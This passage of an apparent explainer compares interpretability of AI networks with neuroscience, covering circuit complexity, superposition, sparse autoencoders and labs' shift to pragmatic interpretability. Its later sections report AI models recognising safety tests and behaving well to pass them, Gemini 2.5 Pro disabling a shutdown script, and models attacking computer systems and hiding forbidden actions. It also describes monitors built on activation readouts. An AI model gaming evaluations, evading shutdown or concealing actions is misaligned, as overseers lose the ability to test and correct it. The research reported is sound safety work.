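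C(x) = M(x) and |C| ≤ u

where |C| is the number of neurons in the circuit. This problem is as hard as the ones Ramaswamy used. It stays hard when the network has few layers, and accepting approximate answers does not rescue it under any of the five kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues tried. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on *every* input is harder still. They think this partly explains why a circuit can look right on a researcher's test data and then fail on other inputs.

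Some useful questions turned out to be easy to answer. Checking which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not another is quick. So is finding a circuit that produces a given behaviour and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so. One way is to remove neurons from the network one at a time until the behaviour stops, as it must by the time none are left. The neurons present just before the last removal form a working circuit, and the last neuron removed is indispensable to it. For 300 neurons, this takes at most 300 tests.

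But the rest of the circuit may be full of neurons that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which deletes parts of a network one by one if the effect on its behaviour is small, mostly finds circuits of this kind. That would explain why the method sometimes finds something interesting, but its circuits can be larger than necessary and may not hold for new inputs.

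All these results concern the worst case. They show that some networks are hard to analyse, but not that trained networks are among them. Ramaswamy gives the same caveat, although he finds it worrying that his hard cases look rather simple. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might have a helpful structure, but say the evidence so far is against it. Their evidence is mainly that current methods often give conflicting results or find circuits that do not match the network's behaviour. One would expect these failures if the networks were intrinsically hard to analyse, but also if the methods were still undeveloped.

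There are other reasons for hope. Computer scientists regularly solve large instances of problems that are just as hard in the worst case, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using the same techniques to find circuits that need to work on only one input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. Researchers also do not always need the smallest circuit. Olah's colleagues explained and rebuilt their curve detectors without proving that they had found the smallest group of neurons that would work.

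The complexity results count against the idea that complete access must eventually yield a complete explanation. They apply to brains as much as to networks, so they give no reason to think brains will be understood first.

### The audience in Lisbon

Olah put his case to neuroscientists in his keynote at the Cosyne conference. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, by a neuroscientist who attended, accepts his technical points but says that brains and language models share a problem, because both tend to spread information over many neurons. It answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether a neuroscientist could understand a chatbot.

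In this account, Olah had misjudged his audience. Ten years earlier, neuroscience was a sensible career for people fascinated by intelligence in general as well as for those fascinated by brains. Many of those interested in intelligence in general have since left for AI research, which also has much more money. The people who still attend neuroscience conferences tend to go because they care about animals and brains. The attendee admitted to being more interested in the intelligence of worms than in superhuman intelligence.

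The attendee thought the talk was poorly received. The audience applauded an openly hostile question, and people posted memes about the talk in the conference chat. This is one person's impression of one evening, but it points to an obstacle that none of the technical arguments address. Olah and Amodei both hope to recruit neuroscientists, but showing that language models are easier to study will not persuade those who have no interest in studying them.

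### Stand-ins for brains

Neuroscientists can gain some of the advantages Olah describes by building artificial networks that imitate parts of a brain. Olah had pointed out that a connectome omits the strength of connections. One team worked around such gaps in the fruit fly's visual system by building a model with the measured wiring of 64 cell types in the pathways that detect motion. They used deep learning methods to adjust the unknown properties of individual neurons and synapses until the model could detect motion. The model's predictions of the neurons' activity agreed with measurements from 26 studies.

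So wiring can reveal much more than Olah's remark might suggest, if researchers know what the circuit is for. The team also found that the approach is more likely to work when each neuron connects to relatively few others, as in real brains, because a sparse connectome leaves fewer possibilities open.

A second approach starts from neural activity. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded from the visual cortex of mice watching videos and trained an artificial network, known as a digital twin, to predict the neurons' responses. The twin could also predict responses to kinds of stimulus absent from its training data, such as moving dots, and needed little extra data to work for a new mouse. Researchers can show the twin as many videos as they like, compute gradients through it, and save their time with live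 animals for the most promising experiments. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, propose building twins of sensory systems and analysing them with mechanistic interpretability, partly in the hope of making AI vision as robust as an animal's.

Olah's doubt about stand-ins applies here, because an image designed to excite the model may contain things that the living neuron does not need. The model may also reach the right answers by the wrong process. In 2020, Tatiana Engel and Mikhail Genkin tested flexible models on artificial data generated by a process they knew. Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* reports that some of the models that predicted the data best were the furthest from that process. In Gershman's medical example, the drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease but can also cause involuntary movements, so a program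 might use the movements to predict the relief. Treating the movements would not change the relief, because the drug works by raising dopamine.

The fly model is less exposed to this problem than the mouse twin because its units correspond to particular cell types, which experimenters can check one at a time. Most units in a digital twin have no such counterpart in the mouse. Zador (2026), in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, complains that neuroscientists who could not understand the brain may end up with a model of it that they cannot understand either. But they would have every weight in the model, and could try to read it as Olah reads InceptionV1. They would then have to test what they found in the mouse to learn whether its brain works the same way.

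## How well the advantages have held up

Olah and his colleagues could say what many of the early neurons in InceptionV1 detected. This worked much less well in the network's last layers, and at first it hardly worked at all in language models. Without knowing what the neurons represent, a researcher gains little from having every activation and weight.

### Three concepts in two numbers

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seem unrelated. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

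Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store three concepts. It can give each concept a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later neuron multiplies the two stored numbers by that concept's direction and adds up the results. If only A is present, the check for A gives 1, and the checks for B and C give −0.5, which the neuron's simple function turns into zero. The network can therefore store three concepts in two numbers and still tell them apart. If A and B occur together, the checks for A and B each give only 0.5, so this works best for concepts that rarely coincide. But neither number stands for a single concept, and the first is −0.5 for both B and C.

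Early work on language models suggested that networks do this on a large scale, which would make reading them neuron by neuron hopeless. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14 for how well a person could interpret them. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata had started used one language model to explain the neurons of another, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

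Many researchers therefore stopped reading neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations, x, as a much longer list of features, f, most of which are zero at any one time. In its basic form it computes

f = max(0, Ex + b) and x̂ = Df + c

and training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

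The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the original activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each feature should correspond to a single concept, like A, B or C above.

Sparse autoencoders had some success on InceptionV1, the network Olah studied. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that they found curve detectors missing from the family researchers had identified by looking at single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. But sparse autoencoders reconstruct a network's activations only approximately, and what they leave out evidently affects the model's performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a language model usually made it predict text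 only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

### Cammarata changes his mind

Cammarata, who helped Olah analyze InceptionV1 and now works at the AI company Goodfire, used to believe in superposition too. In his October essay, he argues that the field misread its main evidence for it. The original example, in *Zoom In*, was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network stored the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it. He never saw a second example and knows of no published one. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape common to both.

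Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1 with the same size and training data but with later design improvements, which engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but 99 to 100% were easy to interpret in the improved version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, where larger versions had several neurons for specific cars. The smallest versions did not have the most superposition, although they should have if a shortage of neurons causes it.

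This is good evidence about InceptionV1, because Cammarata changed the design while holding size and data fixed. Language models are harder to judge. He has done preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model whose weights anyone can download. Its neurons can output negative as well as positive numbers, and he counts each sign as a separate "neuron pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks most of the apparent mixing of functions comes from neurons that start by detecting one pattern and extend to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

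The rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress, because the models, the tools and the standards all changed. Cammarata says his figure depends on what counts as one job and how many of a neuron's weaker responses the researcher includes. A generous reader could find one theme in almost any set of examples, so the better test is whether a description predicts what a neuron does next. Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons pass this test and can be described concisely.

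*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports part of the argument. They looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it active. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the Gospel writer John. In both cases it adds the name "John", although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs alone. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

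### A description for every neuron

Critics mostly doubt how much this achieves. In MIT Technology Review's reporting, Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who worked on the CoinRun study, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

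Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because researchers might have a good short description of nearly every neuron and still know very little about how millions of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some readers have taken his claims too far.

Tigges and colleagues studied a model that sends each token, a word or piece of a word, through a few of its many sub-networks. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks, about 7.8%, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous critic inneratom-ai (2026) points out that these figures come from one model, and reports a test of 23 open models that allowed the same rise in error. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from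 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number needed went up, and the number matters more than the share to a person trying to follow a computation. The largest Gemma 3 model used about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

Readable neurons would not make the weights readable either. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers. That list is too short for every component to have its own place, so components overlap. As a result, the calculated connection between two components can be large even if they are never active together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study such connections, which are useless or even harmful to the model, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They had to train a one-layer transformer to do this because nobody could point to specific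 examples in an existing one.

This counts against Olah's hope of reading algorithms "directly off the weights", at least in language models. Researchers also need to know which components are active together in practice, which they can learn through Olah's first advantage, unlimited recording. Anthropic researchers ran millions of tokens through Claude 3.5 Haiku and found many connections between components that were never active at the same time.

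### Pictures and causes

Olah used feature visualization to tell causes from correlations. In 2021, Judy Borowski and colleagues tested how much the pictures it produces help people. They showed participants images that strongly excite one detector in InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs would also excite it. With pictures made by the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, participants chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs, the baseline, they chose correctly 92% of the time.

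So the pictures are informative, but a few well-chosen photographs are more informative. The test slightly favours photographs, since participants had to make predictions about photographs, and it didn't include cases like the watermark, where natural images mislead. Robert Geirhos and colleagues raised a more serious problem in 2023. They altered networks so that feature visualization produced pictures they had chosen, while the networks processed ordinary photographs as before. They also found that an unaltered InceptionV1 processes the artificial pictures very differently from natural images through much of the network. A picture can therefore accurately show what excites a neuron without showing what the neuron does when the network processes ordinary images.

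Ablation can also be misleading. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind studied how a language model with 7 billion parameters recalled facts. When they switched off one attention layer, which moves information between words, a later attention layer often compensated by contributing more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. A researcher who saw little change in the answer might wrongly conclude that the disabled layer did nothing. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain its spare capacity.

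The same year, Peter Hase and colleagues edited facts at many different layers of GPT-J, an open-weight model, and found that a test researchers had used to locate facts gave almost no guidance about which layer to edit. The test scrambles a question's wording inside the model, then restores the activations in one place at a time until the right answer returns. The place where restoring worked best had seemed likely to be where the model stored the fact, and so the best place to edit it. But Hase and colleagues could change a fact by editing layers where it did not seem to be stored.

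In both experiments the interventions had real effects and the obvious interpretation was wrong, much as with the Donkey Kong transistor. Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tested methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, although the models scored worse on questions about it.

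Easy interventions have been more successful as a means of control. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. As Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, researchers took the model's activations for a prompt that described a test and for one that described a real user, and subtracted the difference from the model's activations as it ran. This technique, called steering, raised misbehaviour to roughly 8%. Researchers cannot easily be sure that steering works only by removing the suspicion of being tested, and some steering stopped the model from mentioning tests without changing its behaviour. Still, neuroscientists could not intervene as precisely on a person who suspected an experiment.

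### Who can look

Olah's sixth advantage, that everyone can study the same network, still holds for open-weight models. Goodfire, Shone and Dunlap, and the pseudonymous critic of Goodfire's work all used models that anyone can download, so readers who disagree about a neuron can examine it themselves. This partly explains how a dispute that began with an essay in October had led to measurements on 23 models by the end of November.

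The companies behind the leading commercial models mostly keep the weights private. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's methods work on models whose designs are secret, but expects at least some of the methods to carry over. Outsiders who doubt a result about Claude cannot buy a copy of its weights, so in this respect they are worse off than neuroscientists, who can buy more mice to check a result about mice.

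Researchers inside AI companies have a corresponding advantage. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes part of the success of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic to the team being among the first to examine each new model's internals and having private records of how the model was trained. Google DeepMind researchers read such records for Gemini 3 Pro and found signs that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested, as well as odd outputs such as "My trust in reality is fading".

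Companies can share methods without sharing weights. When Anthropic published a tool for translating activations into text in May 2026, it released the code and versions of the tool for popular open models. Others can check whether the method works in general, but not what Anthropic found with it inside Claude. Access to a model also matters less if the methods for studying it take too much compute. Google DeepMind owns Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its team found that its more elaborate methods took a lot of compute to run on the model.

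### Two laboratories change course

If complete access were enough to fully understand a network, researchers at the leading companies would be the most likely to have done so by now. Instead, two of the largest teams have moved away from that goal.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own. The obstacles it listed included superposition, the errors of sparse autoencoders, and self-repair of the kind McGrath found, which keeps interventions from giving clean results. Models had also become harder to follow, because they now write long chains of reasoning, use other software and act over many steps. But they had also begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as deception and awareness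 of being tested. The team now picks a task relevant to safety, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, and judges methods by whether they help with it.

Judged this way, sparse autoencoders do well in some tasks and badly in others. Nanda says they are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. When researchers already know which concept they are looking for, simpler tools work better, including steering and linear probes (small classifiers trained to detect a concept in a model's activations). Sometimes the simplest method doesn't require access to the model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed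 the prompt to say that shutdown did, the model complied every time. The team no longer believes that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying it from outside.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, reached a similar view of the record a few months earlier. He thought networks should be much easier to understand than biological systems because people designed and built them, but he could not name a clear case where interpretability had made AI safer. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model to fix it. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is a better candidate because the ordinary tests had stopped working and an intervention on the model's activations partly restored them, though this required very little understanding of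 how the model works.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* disagrees with the change of direction and defends the original aim of fully understanding networks. It argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on, and cites progress in finding circuits that are both simpler and more faithful to the network. Google DeepMind's team sees this work as one bet among several that should have to prove itself on the same practical tasks, but does not say it should stop.

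Anthropic, where Olah works, followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to break models into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed its priorities partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and partly because new needs have arisen. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide, because newer models can do more without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

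Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving practical. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which trains two copies of the model. One learns to turn a set of activations into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to contain information about the activations. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model's activations reflected a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention it.

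But the training does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. The approach also uses one unexplained network to describe another, which falls far short of reading an algorithm off the weights. Anthropic nevertheless uses such tools as the basis for monitors on models in everyday use. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
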